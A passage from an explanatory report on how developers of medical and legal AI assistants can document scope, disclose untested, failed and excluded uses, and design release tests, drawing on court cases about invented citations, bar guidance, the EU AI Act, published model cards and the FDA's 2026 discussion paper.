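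**Supervision.** Managing lawyers must have clear policies on which AI tools staff may use and how, and they remain responsible for work they delegate. A supervisor therefore needs to know when a colleague has used AI and which outputs need checking. The developer can supply a log of questions and answers for the firm to inspect, and training materials for the current version of the tool. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm that Goodman interviewed, requires anyone who passes on AI-generated work to disclose the use of AI, confirm they have checked the work and be able to provide the sources.

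The ABA's model rules forbid lawyers from making false statements of law to a court and require them to disclose binding authority directly against their client's position if the other side has not. In England and Wales, solicitors must draw the court's attention to relevant cases they know of. The SRA expects them to be sure that each case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and supports the argument.

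A lawyer who uses the case-law assistant needs a link from each summary to the paragraphs it is based on, a list of the courts covered and the date on which the collection ends. The collection ends on 30 June 2026, so a lawyer preparing for a hearing in December must search elsewhere for later judgments.

More recent guidance also covers AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include separate guidelines on agents and on supervising vendors. California updated its guidance in May, and Internet For Lawyers reports that lawyers there must manually review any AI-generated filing. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports that the Florida Bar is considering a stricter opinion, under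 which agents should never take depositions or negotiate claims. A final vote is likely in spring 2027. A developer that adds agent functions to a research tool should check each state's position before including them in the intended use.

### Invented citations and court rules

Courts enforce the duty of candour most visibly when a filing cites a case that does not exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and lecturer in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of decisions about AI-invented material in court filings. He had identified about 712 cases by late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

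The quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The four figures total 1,390, but the database grew by about 1,620 over the same period, so more than 200 of the additions were probably older cases he found late.

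The total is also much larger than the number of lawyers whom courts have punished. Vaquill AI, a legal-data company, analysed the 1,492 US entries on 12 October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction. Among lawyer entries that included a sum of money, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38. Courts seldom established which tool was responsible. Of the lawyer entries, 117 named one, and roughly 30 to 40 of those named a product sold to lawyers. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the database cannot be used to calculate an error rate for any product.

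Counsel in *United States v. Farris* admitted using one of those products, Westlaw's CoCounsel, an AI assistant from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters. The Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, decided the case in April 2026 and warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." That warning qualifies the ABA's suggestion that specialised tools may need less checking. A publisher's reputation is a weak reason to check less, and test results for the task in question would be a better one.

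The leading English decision of 2026, *Cork v Smith*, concerned the large law firm Pinsent Masons. A junior associate submitted an inaccurate citation from an AI tool the firm was piloting. When the judge queried it, the associate replied with an AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate. The lawyers responsible for the case did not know the associate had used AI. The judge criticised the firm for failing to supervise. The firm apologised and referred itself to the SRA.

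The judge could read the transcript of the associate's session, which showed that the tool had repeatedly displayed reminders to check citations against authoritative sources. A developer that lists such a reminder as a safeguard should therefore have evidence that users act on it. The transcript also shows why a log is useful, though here the firm's supervisors could have used it before the hearing.

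In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the English High Court said it would probably be appropriate to refer a lawyer who puts false citations before a court to their regulator. The Solicitors Regulation Authority received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society Gazette. A barrister's tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 confirmed or suspected UK cases in October.

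Some courts have also written the duty to check into their filing rules. The New York State Unified Court System (2026) allows lawyers to use AI in preparing court papers without disclosing it, but its Part 161, in force since 1 June, requires them to verify independently that a filing contains no fabricated material. An accompanying model rule, partly reproduced by LexBlog (2026), applies to parties as well as attorneys. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), another state has changed its rules to make filers verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered but did not adopt a rule requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI. These rules apply only to the people who file documents, not to the developers of the tools.

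### AI used by judges in the European Union

The EU AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help a judicial authority, such as a court, research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts (Annex III, point 8(a)). This includes systems that others use on the authority's behalf, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. From 2 December 2027, providers of these systems will owe the same documentation and testing duties as providers of high-risk medical AI.

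Most products for law firms fall outside this category because a lawyer who researches a client's case is not acting for the court. If the developer of the case-law assistant sold an Irish version to a Dublin law firm for advising clients, point 8(a) would not apply, but the same version would normally be high-risk if sold to Irish judges for researching their judgments. The category excludes purely administrative court work, such as removing names from judgments. The Act also exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk.

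A court could also make a law-firm product high-risk by using it for a new purpose. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in this way takes on the provider's duties. The product's documents should therefore state whether the developer supports use by judges. Otherwise, a court might adopt the product without realising that nobody had tested it for judicial work, or that the court had become the provider.

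### Law firms that deliver their services through AI

In England and Wales, the closest thing to advance approval is the authorisation a new law firm needs from the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), even if software does most of the firm's work. The SRA announced its first authorisation of a purely AI-based firm, Garfield.Law, on 6 May 2025, as the law firm Dechert noted. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. Approval took eight months, the Law Society Gazette reported.

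The SRA described several limits and checks:

- The system cannot propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models.
- It takes a step only after the client has approved it.
- The firm has processes for checking the quality of work, protecting confidential information and avoiding conflicts of interest.
- The firm supervises and monitors the system, with closer oversight of claims during the launch phase.
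- Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

Garfield also says that it gives no advice on the merits of a case, according to Legal Era. The restriction on case law removes a known weakness from the service, so clients do not have to catch those errors. A research product cannot adopt the same restriction, because its purpose is to find case law. The SRA's announcement includes no test results or pass mark. The SRA's approval covers this firm's arrangements, so another firm using the same base model could not rely on it.

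Other authorised firms have chosen different controls. LawFairy assesses immigration cases with fixed rules. Generative AI supports the interface but does not decide the legal conclusions (Rose, 2026, *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*). At Conclusive Legal, which launched in November 2026, a language model writes first drafts and a solicitor checks everything before it leaves the firm. Its founder told Legal Futures that the model works only from trusted sources, leaving "no room" for hallucinations (*AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*, 2026).

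That claim is too strong, because the UNC Law Library points to published research in which retrieval-based legal tools produced false answers. The founder also reported that the system found 151 of 152 issues planted in a document. This is promising, but a client would need to know what the issues were, who planted them and how many false alarms the system raised. The result also comes from a single document and doesn't measure whether the system cites cases correctly.

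### A voluntary model of documentation

Developers can go further than the law requires. Free Law Project, a US non-profit that publishes court records and builds legal research tools, does so in its *Artificial Intelligence Policies for Development of AI Systems*. The policies require a completed model card before any model goes into production. The person responsible for the feature and a reviewer must also produce an evaluation report before production and at each major update.

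The card has sections for the base model, the data, the test results, an analysis of failures, known limitations and the version history. Developers must check that the test data represents actual use, both overall and on features that might affect performance, such as jurisdiction, court level, case type and document length. If the test data contains too few examples of some group, developers must note this on the card. They must also check for leakage, which occurs when test examples appear in the training data and inflate the score.

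Free Law Project re-evaluates each deployed model at least once a year, and sooner after a major update, a change in the system's scope or a significant shift in the material it receives. Higher-stakes uses require more review, monitoring and documentation. Outputs that inform legal decisions need defined quality thresholds and a route for human review or appeal. Under these rules, if the developer of the case-law assistant added Scottish judgments to the collection, it would have to evaluate the product again and update the card before offering it to Scottish lawyers.

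Free Law Project's *Artificial Intelligence Development Policy* (2026), an interim version for March and April, barred any model from production until developers had evaluated it on a representative test set of examples kept out of training. The undated policy, which appears to have replaced it, allows another method if the card describes it and explains why it is sufficient. This exception makes sense for a minor feature that doesn't justify a full test set. For a high-stakes product, a reader should examine the explanation closely, because a developer could use the exception to avoid a difficult test.

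The policy has limits as a template for commercial products. It sets no numerical pass marks, does not require Free Law Project to publish the cards, and relies on the organisation to enforce its own rules. A law firm can still use it as a checklist when asking a vendor for documents.

### Whether professional duty and contract are enough

One view is that the law needs no disclosure rules for these products because lawyers are already responsible for their work and can negotiate with vendors. Invented citations support this view well, because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes whatever the developer has disclosed, and Goodman describes *Cork v Smith* as a failure of governance rather than technology. Firms can also run their own tests, as the ABA's contract example suggests. Detailed disclosure rules might quickly become outdated and would add costs that small vendors could struggle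 to meet.

The opposing view is that lawyers cannot verify information that developers do not disclose. Checking every case in an answer will not reveal an important case that the product missed. Alex Smith of the software company iManage also told Goodman that mistakes in contracts may go unnoticed until something goes wrong, whereas an opponent in court has a reason to look for the other side's mistakes. Goodman adds that there are no reliable accuracy statistics for legal AI because the material is confidential.

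A firm's own tests give limited assurance. If the case-law assistant misses no important case in 20 representative questions, it could still miss one in up to about 14% of such questions, at the usual 95% confidence level. The developer can run a much larger test once and share the results with every customer. Only the developer can explain what it changed between versions and, unless its supplier publishes the terms, where client data goes.

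The second view is more convincing for anything a lawyer cannot see in an individual answer. Professional duty determines who is responsible for an error but does not give that person the information needed to prevent it. A firm can get that information by contract if it knows what to ask for and has enough bargaining power. A large firm might obtain test reports and advance notice of changes, while a sole practitioner will usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Small firms would therefore gain most if developers published this information.

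## Stating what was evaluated and what is not supported

A hospital or law firm that asks a vendor for test information first needs to know what the tests covered. The developer provides this in a scope statement, which describes the uses it offers, the conditions it tested and the uses for which it makes no claim.

A developer can start the statement by listing the dimensions along which use can vary, such as the patient's age or the language of the question, and recording the values it tested for each. It then identifies likely or dangerous uses outside those values and explains why it does not support each of them.

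### The dimensions of scope

Eight dimensions cover most of the differences that matter in medicine and law: the task, the user, the patient population or legal jurisdiction, the language, the type of input, the length of the conversation, the date of the source material, and the product's version and configuration. The developer should settle the list before testing, because afterwards it might be tempted to drop a dimension on which the product did badly.

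The table gives possible entries for the medication assistant (invented).

| Dimension | Intended use | Evaluated scope |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Questions about doses and drug interactions | Both kinds of question |
| User | Hospital pharmacists, including trainees | Qualified pharmacists only |
| Population | Adult inpatients | Adult inpatients, none of them pregnant |
| Language | English | English |
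| Input type | Typed questions, with or without pasted notes | Typed questions without pasted notes |
| Length of conversation | Any number of follow-up questions | One question and up to two follow-ups |
| Date of source material | The hospital's current formulary | Formulary of 1 September 2026 |
| Version and configuration | Version 1.0 | Version 1.0, with the base model, instructions, filter and search settings recorded at release |

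The evaluated scope is narrower than the intended use in five rows. For each one, the developer can run more tests, stop offering that use, or leave the gap open and disclose it. Disclosure might be enough for trainees, but it would be a poor choice for pregnancy, because some common medicines can harm a fetus and a pharmacist could reasonably assume that "adult inpatients" includes pregnant women.

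Mitchell and colleagues drew a similar distinction in the original model card template, which *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reprints. Under "Factors", developers list the factors that could affect performance ("relevant factors") separately from those on which they report results ("evaluation factors"). The template has no separate entries for relevant and evaluated uses.

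Version and configuration are easy to neglect because a product usually keeps its name when they change. MedGemma is a family of medical models that Google lets developers download and adapt. According to Google's card for version 1.5, reproduced by the Hugging Face user zero0303 in *medgemma-1.5-4b-it*, the smaller model's score on the MedQA exam questions rose from 64.4% to 69.1% between versions 1 and 1.5, but its score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, fell from 73.4% to 68.2%. A developer who tested version 1 on research questions could not safely reuse the result for version 1.5. Compressing a model can also affect its performance. *MedGemma 1.5 4B IT*, which documents a copy with less precise stored numbers, tells developers to test the effect of that change before any real use.

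The configuration also includes the prompt. *NitiBench+* (2026), which tests language models on Thai legal questions tied to particular dates, used the same prompt for every model. It cautions that tuning a prompt to one model can change that model's score.

The same researchers found that the version of the law a model was given had only a modest effect on its results. Giving it any legal text at all mattered more, adding between 0.8 and 2.4 points. The date of the source material can still matter, because an average over many questions is a poor measure of performance on the few in which the law has changed. A lawyer with one of those questions may get a completely wrong answer.

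The developer should also record how many test cases each score is based on. Google reported that MedGemma 1.5 scored 56% on AfriMed-QA, a set of African medical questions, but tested it on only 25 of them. Fourteen correct answers out of 25 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 37% to 73%. Stating only that the model was "tested on African medical questions" would be accurate but would give a Nairobi hospital very little to rely on. The documentation for *NitiBench+* states that each of its 17 areas of law has between 56 and 146 questions.

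Testing each value separately does not test the combinations. Even three values in each of eight dimensions give 6,561 combinations, far more than any developer could test properly. The medication assistant might do well with kidney patients and in long conversations when each is tested separately, yet no longer account for a patient's kidney disease by the tenth message. The developer therefore has to choose the combinations most likely to cause harm, test them, and name them in the statement.

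### Untested, failed and excluded uses

Everything outside the evaluated scope is unsupported, but for different reasons. The developer has no results for an untested use. A failed use did not meet the acceptance criterion when the developer tested it. An excluded use is one the developer would not offer whatever the results, for a legal, ethical or professional reason.

Readers need to know why a use is not supported because the reason affects what they do next. Suppose a hospital wants to use the medication assistant for patients on dialysis, whose kidneys no longer clear many drugs. If the developer has not tested this use, the pharmacy department could write a set of dialysis questions and run its own trial. If the assistant failed the developer's test, a good result on a smaller local trial would be weak evidence against that failure, and the hospital should first ask what has changed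 since. If the developer excluded dialysis because it thinks only a kidney specialist should set these doses, a good test score would not resolve that objection.

New tests can bring an untested use into scope. A failed use needs a repair and then another test. An excluded use stays out of scope until the reason for excluding it no longer holds.

If a model fails testing for a use and the developer excludes that use, the developer should disclose both facts, because the exclusion alone can hide the failure. For example, a developer whose product gave dangerous answers about dialysis patients could truthfully state "Not intended for patients on dialysis" and omit the more embarrassing test result.

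The usual templates do little to prevent this. Mitchell and colleagues' template has a single entry for out-of-scope uses. The instructions in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still combine uses the model was not designed for, potential misuse and situations where someone might misapply it. They also add a helpful item for suggesting more suitable models in those situations.

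Combining the reasons can be sensible in software that has to decide quickly. LingSante MedGuard is a program that checks medical answers for risks. According to the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), it labels an answer "Unsafe" if it finds a violation or if missing information leaves a serious concern unresolved. A filter that blocks answers can treat these two cases alike, but a hospital deciding whether to run its own tests has to distinguish them.

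### Finding unsupported uses before users do

A developer will think of some unsupported uses without help, such as use with children when the product is meant for adults. To find the others, it can use risk management methods from medical devices and then check the results against what practitioners do.

**Hazard analysis.** ISO 14971 places intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse near the start of the risk analysis (ISO, 2019). Agarwal's *Begin Your Risk Analysis with Intended Use and Foreseeable Misuse* recommends defining the medical purpose, patients, users and setting first, then listing the misuses, and repeating both steps as the design develops. ISO notes that the standard's process can also serve products that some countries do not class as medical devices, so a developer whose medication assistant falls outside the American device definition can still use it. Nothing requires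 the developer of a legal product to do so, but they can apply the method by substituting harm to a client, such as a missed deadline, for injury to a patient.

The analysis begins with a hazard and traces the events that could lead from it to an injury. One hazard for the medication assistant is a dose too high for a patient on dialysis. The pharmacist asks about the drug without mentioning dialysis. The search returns the general formulary entry, and the base model copies the standard dose from it. The filter passes the answer because the dose appears in the entry. The pharmacist, who is covering three wards, accepts the answer, and the drug builds up in the patient's blood.

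The developer could act at each step by making the product ask about kidney function, testing questions that leave out the dialysis, or listing dialysis as an unsupported use. To decide, it estimates how severe the harm would be and how likely the sequence is. ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels. Two careful developers could therefore accept different levels of risk, so a reader should ask for the criteria as well as the list of unsupported uses.

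A checklist of known errors helps at the start. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* lists risks that include unsuitable drugs, harmful combinations, errors of dose or unit, misread test results and missing warnings about urgent conditions. In one example, an answer recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and cites an American guideline that excludes patients with LDL cholesterol above 190 mg/dL. The patient's level is 195, so the guideline does not support the recommendation, though the drug may well be right for this patient. The medication assistant could make the same mistake by showing a genuine formulary entry that does not apply to the patient, so its developer should check the formulary for entries with exclusions.

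The developer can also go through the eight dimensions and ask what happens just outside the tested values, such as with a patient aged 17, a question half in Polish, a third follow-up, or a formulary revised last week. This takes an afternoon and often produces more realistic cases than asking colleagues to imagine serious failures.

Records of past use, such as questions that pharmacists sent to a hospital's medicines information service or that lawyers typed into an older research tool, show what people ask. The developer removes details that could identify patients or clients, sorts a sample by the eight dimensions, and looks for groups of questions that no test covers. A random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given kind of question that makes up 1% of the total. Rarer kinds, which may be the most dangerous, need a larger sample or a targeted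 search.

Records of similar products are useful too. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, recommends reviewing comparable products on the market for known usability problems and showing that users of the new device can avoid them. For the case-law assistant, published court decisions about AI-invented citations are such a record. All these records may miss questions that people would ask a fluent assistant but would never have typed into a search box.

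Interviews with practitioners can reveal uses that leave no record. Most pharmacists asked whether they would use the assistant for children will correctly say no. Asking about a recent night shift works better, including which wards they covered, what they had to look up and whom they could call. A pharmacist who describes covering the children's ward alone at 3 a.m. has identified an unsupported use that the developer must address. An employment lawyer might mention a client with offices in Leeds and Glasgow, and so raise the question of Scottish law without thinking of it as a limit of the product.

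ISO 14971 uses **foreseeable misuse** much as the EU AI Act does, to mean unintended use that results from predictable human behaviour. The Johner Institute, which advises device manufacturers, distinguishes it from abnormal use, such as a hospital technician switching off a respirator's alarms because the alarms are distracting. Agarwal, by contrast, counts abnormal use as one kind of misuse. For a scope statement, the classification matters less than whether the developer could have predicted the behaviour.

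In *Cork v Smith*, an associate defended an AI tool's citation with an AI-generated explanation. People under pressure naturally ask a tool to confirm its own answer, so the developer of the case-law assistant should list using the assistant to check its own citations as an unsupported use and direct lawyers to the judgment itself.

Whether the product should decline a question outside its scope, warn the user or answer normally is a separate decision about its refusal boundary.

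### Four published documents

Real documents show how far current practice is from this. CHAI's 2024 draft Applied Model Card includes a completed example for BriefCase-Triage, an Aidoc product that flags suspected bleeding on brain scans. The product is an image classifier, but the card has the same fields for language models. Google's *MedLM* card, from December 2023 and updated in February 2024, covers an early pair of medical language models and is now of historical interest. The MedGemma 1.5 card dates from January 2026. In law, Free Law Project's *Semantic Search* (2025) describes a model that retrieves text but does not write any, which the organization uses to match queries with court opinions on its site CourtListener.

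| Dimension | BriefCase-Triage | MedLM | MedGemma 1.5 | CourtListener search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Flag suspected bleeding for priority review | Draft answers and summaries | Starting point for medical products | Find opinions relevant to a query |
| User | Trained medical specialists | Health professionals and other experts, not patients | Developers | The site's search system, outside developers and researchers |
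| Population or jurisdiction | Adults; 220 test cases from five US sites | No test results by patient group | No results by age or sex | US courts; sample from 184 of about 2,000 |
| Language | Not applicable | Not given | Safety tests mainly in English | English |
| Input type | Head scans without contrast dye | Text | Text and images | Opinions and queries; test queries written by a model |
| Length of conversation | Not applicable | Not given | More than one turn not evaluated | Not applicable |
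| Date of source material | Scans from 2015 to 2022 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Version | V2, May 2022 | Two models, December 2023 | 1.5.0, January 2026 | 1.0, November 2025 |

CHAI asks developers to use the out-of-scope field to list tasks, situations and patient populations where they caution against use. Aidoc's entry begins "Only for use in workflow triage" and says that only trained specialists should use the product. This repeats the intended use and identifies no untested or failed case. The test results further down the card are more informative. Aidoc lists approvals or availability in Europe, Canada, Australia, South Africa and elsewhere, but the reported study used scans from five US sites, so a hospital in Johannesburg can see that the study did not include patients like its own.

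Aidoc also entered "None" under known biases. It had found no significant differences by age, gender or location, but the race of the patients in the study was unavailable. An accurate entry would have been "No difference found by age, gender or location; race not assessed." CHAI comes close to requiring such an entry, because the fairness part of its instructions asks developers to describe what they did not consider, and why. CHAI said the example was still under review. On its *Applied Model Card* page, CHAI still calls the card a draft, though it now has a public registry of completed cards that includes the Aidoc example.

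The MedLM card describes the model's scope mostly through prohibitions. Google wrote that the model "must not be used for any diagnostic or therapeutic purpose" and barred direct use by patients. Its examples of forbidden uses include suggesting follow-up after a mammogram and ranking treatments for depression. Both closely resemble the FDA's examples of software that counts as a medical device. The exclusions therefore seem to follow the regulatory boundary, and a hospital could not learn from them whether anyone had tested MedLM on these tasks or whether it had performed badly.

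Google acknowledged that MedLM might be less accurate for some groups, but named no group and gave no figures. The card names nine sets of medical questions and refers to a research paper for details. It does not mention that the model has no built-in way to account for changes in medical consensus over time. This limit matters greatly in practice, for example to a pharmacist, but Google explains it only in a separate document, Google Cloud's *MedLM models overview*.

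The MedGemma 1.5 card is better in one respect, because Google separates the uses it did not evaluate from those it does not intend. The model "has not been evaluated or optimized for multi-turn applications", so a developer building a chat product knows which tests to run. Google also states that the outputs are not intended to directly inform diagnosis or treatment. The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis* explains that the licence requires regulatory approval as a medical device before anyone uses the model for direct diagnosis or treatment. The exclusion is therefore partly conditional, which someone who reads only the limitations would miss.

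The card also contradicts itself. Under limitations, Google writes that MedGemma "has not been evaluated in use cases that involve comprehension of multiple images", but earlier it reports a score of 65.7% on a test of disease progression in chest X-rays, which it describes as comparing current scans with older ones. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* contains the same sentence about multiple images, so Google probably carried it over when it added the new abilities. A developer cannot tell from the card which uses of multiple images remain untested. Google DeepMind's marketing page, *High-dimensional medical imaging*, adds to the confusion by offering "support for preclinical interviews, triaging, and clinical decisions" and putting the warning against directly informing such decisions in a footnote.

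Free Law Project's search card has the clearest scope wording of the four. The scope includes US case law but excludes foreign law, other kinds of documents such as filings, and text in other languages. The developers admit that a language model wrote the test queries and that real users may phrase theirs differently. They also found better performance on recent opinions and on courts that issue many opinions.

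The model was evaluated on far fewer courts than its stated scope includes. The training and test opinions came from a sample covering 184 courts, 20 of which supplied about half of it, so about 1,800 courts are in scope but contributed no opinions. The developers report that their model had the best test results of those they compared, but they do not give the scores or a date range for the opinions. Free Law Project's current policy requires a date range, but the organisation published its policies only in August 2026, according to its *Announcing our AI policies* (2026). The blank form in its *Model Card Template* still has just one field for "scope and limitations", so a future card could have the same gap between the courts in scope and the courts tested.

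Cards for legal models that write text can be much vaguer. Equall's *Model Card for SaulLM-54B-Instruct*, from 2024, describes training data from "US and European legal databases", so a lawyer in Edinburgh cannot tell whether it included Scottish law. Equall cautions that the training information runs "up to a certain point in time" but gives no date. The Vanderbilt Data Science Institute published a model to help people in Tennessee with advance directives and end-of-life care, but left the placeholder "[More Information Needed]" in the card's out-of-scope field.

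### Weak and strong statements

A strong statement lets a professional decide whether it applies to their patient or case. The table contains examples for both invented products, and all its test results are also invented.

| Product and use | Weak statement | Strong statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication assistant: child | "Not for clinical use without validation." | "Not tested in patients under 18." | Untested |
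| Medication assistant: patient on dialysis | "Accuracy may vary in complex patients." | "Failed testing for patients on dialysis. In version 1.0, 7 of 60 answers left out a necessary dose change. Our limit was 1." | Failed |
| Medication assistant: suspected poisoning | "Does not replace professional judgement." | "We exclude suspected poisoning and other emergencies because the pharmacist may have no time to check the source." | Excluded |
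| Case-law assistant: later judgment | "May not reflect recent developments." | "The collection ends on 30 June 2026. In 20 test questions that depended on a later judgment, the assistant never found it, and 14 answers gave no warning." | Failed |
| Case-law assistant: Scottish law | "Designed for UK employment lawyers." | "Not tested on Scottish law. The collection covers England and Wales only." | Untested |
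| Case-law assistant: people without a lawyer | "For professional use." | "We exclude use by people representing themselves, who may be unable to check a summary against the judgment." | Excluded |

A pharmacist with a 15-year-old patient can act on the statement "Not tested in patients under 18." "Not for clinical use without validation" is too general to help, because it would be true of any medical product and leaves the hospital to work out which patients or tasks need validation. Along with the age limit, the developer could state that the formulary entries are for adults and that children's doses often depend on weight, so that nobody tries to scale down an adult dose.

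The later judgment is a harder case. Suppose an appeal tribunal changes the test for calculating holiday pay on 15 September 2026 (an invented judgment), and a solicitor asks the assistant about holiday pay in December. The assistant finds the older cases and summarises them correctly. Every citation is genuine, so the answer would pass the checks that courts now demand, but the advice is out of date. This case is worth testing even though the assistant cannot find a judgment it does not have, because the test shows what it does instead. In the invented results, most answers gave the solicitor no reason to search further.

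The description "Designed for UK employment lawyers" is vague, and it invites lawyers to use the assistant for Scottish questions, which nobody tested. Much employment legislation is the same in Scotland as in England and Wales, so the assistant would often be right about Scottish questions, and a lawyer might come to trust it. But contract law and the courts differ. An employee usually has six years to sue in the civil courts for breach of contract in England, but five in Scotland. An answer based on English judgments could therefore lead a Scottish lawyer to start a claim too late. If the assistant later fails a test on Scottish questions, the developer should replace "not tested" with the result.

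A strong statement also includes the version or date it depends on. Free Law Project's practice of listing what is in scope beside what is out of scope would suit both products if the developer added the reason for each exclusion. Each statement should refer the reader to the test it is based on.

### When there are too many uses to list

A common objection is that none of this can work for a language model, because it accepts almost any question and nobody can list everything people might ask. Eglovitch reports that the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper includes uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use among the risks of generative AI. The agency also doubts that evaluation methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" will suit these products. A long list of exclusions could also do harm, since a reader may assume that any use missing from it is safe.

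The objection is right about listing uses, but a developer can set limits on each dimension without listing them. It can state the range of ages, the courts and the number of conversation turns it tested, and treat everything else as untested by default. It then needs separate entries only for failed and excluded uses and for the untested ones that its hazard analysis found likely or dangerous. *NitiBench+* shows that such a statement can be short and need not list other legal systems. The benchmark covers Thai law, with cases from three high courts, and leaves out military courts, lower courts and advisory rulings from government agencies.

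The task is the hardest dimension to bound in this way. "Dosing questions" is ambiguous, because a pharmacist who asks for the dose of a drug may be asking whether the patient should have it at all. Describing the permitted answer helps. For example, the developer could limit the claim to answers that give the formulary dose for a drug and condition named in the question, which would leave the choice of drug outside the scope. There may also be a dimension that nobody thought of, such as misspelled drug names, so the developer has to add to the list as users reveal gaps.

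The objection applies most strongly to developers of base models. Google cannot know what others will build with MedGemma, so it reasonably leaves them to validate their own uses. But the developer of a finished product has chosen the users, the documents and the tasks it advertises. If it cannot describe a task well enough to collect representative test questions, it has no basis for claiming that the product performs that task safely.

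## Designing the release tests

A scope statement needs supporting test results. Before testing, the developer chooses test cases that represent the stated scope, defines what counts as a serious error, sets the acceptance criterion and appoints independent graders. It then tests the exact product it means to release. These steps come first because a developer who has already seen the results can adjust the definition or the criterion until the product passes.

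The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper contains the fullest public design for such tests. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA says it does not propose expectations for the evidence in future submissions. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. A developer can borrow the design, even for a product that is not a device, but cannot claim that following it satisfies the FDA.

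### Placing the product on the FDA's two axes

The FDA would judge the risk of each function by how independently it acts and by the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe. The least independent functions give non-directive information, such as a risk score for a future heart attack. Next are functions that give information directing an action, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care, followed by those that act under a clinician's supervision and those that act fully autonomously.

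How independently a device acts does not alone determine its risk. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA compared a device that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat on its own with one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A device that only gives information can also carry high risk. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA puts advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high on the grid and advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy low.

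The placement also depends on the user, since a patient may be less able than a professional to spot a wrong answer. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA raises a similar question about generalists using a tool in a specialist field. A conversation may begin with general information and become more directive, so the FDA would assess realistic conversations as a whole. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an answer less directive.

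The medication assistant (an invented example) gives the user little direction when it lists known drug interactions, but it directs an action when it gives a single dose. A wrong dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, is usually much more harmful than a wrong dose of a laxative. The developer should therefore test doses of high-risk drugs as a separate group, with more cases and a stricter criterion.

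Covington points out that the FDA does not say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to existing device classes. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a product on either axis. It also warns that abrupt category lines could tempt companies to design around a boundary instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber represents businesses that would bear the cost, but its objection about placement matters to hospitals too, since two vendors could describe the same function differently. A developer that uses the axes should explain each placement.

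### The ten benchmarking elements

The FDA calls its approach "competency-based" because it draws loosely on how clinicians qualify. A developer can't test a product on every possible question, just as examiners don't test a doctor on every possible patient. The agency proposes starting with benchmarking, which uses well-defined, reusable tests outside clinical care, and then moving to clinical confirmation.

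Innolitics lists ten benchmarking elements from the paper. The developer would choose those that suit the product's intended use and risk. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Element | What the FDA would examine | Example for the medication assistant |
|---|---|---|
| S.1 Safety-critical recognition and escalation | Recognising danger in time, without false reassurance or needless alarm | A dose question that mentions signs of an overdose |
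| S.2 Scope maintenance | Staying within scope under manipulation and in long conversations; refusing too much also fails | A follow-up question about a child |
| S.3 Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information | Two formulary entries that conflict |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Guidelines, contraindications, interactions and special populations | A drug that is unsafe in liver failure |
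| E.2 Information gathering and analysis | Follow-up questions and premature conclusions | A question that omits kidney function |
| E.3 Quantitative analysis | Doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values | A body weight of 700 kg |
| E.4 Communication and comprehension | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language and automation bias | An option worded like an order |
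| R.1 Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewording, order of inputs and long conversations | One question in five wordings |
| R.2 Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels | Questions about patients over 80 |
| A.1 Agentic competencies | Planning within limits, noticing tool errors and human checks before irreversible actions | None, because the assistant takes no actions |

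The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of competency, and for documentation it is right. "Tested on 600 dosing and interaction questions about adult inpatients" is much more useful to a pharmacist than "competent in clinical knowledge". The ten elements work better as a checklist for finding tests the developer has forgotten.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarking may miss problems that appear only with real users, patients and working routines. The FDA is therefore considering five forms of clinical confirmation, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure:

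1. In retrospective evaluation, the developer runs the product on real inputs from past patients, adding synthetic cases where data are scarce.
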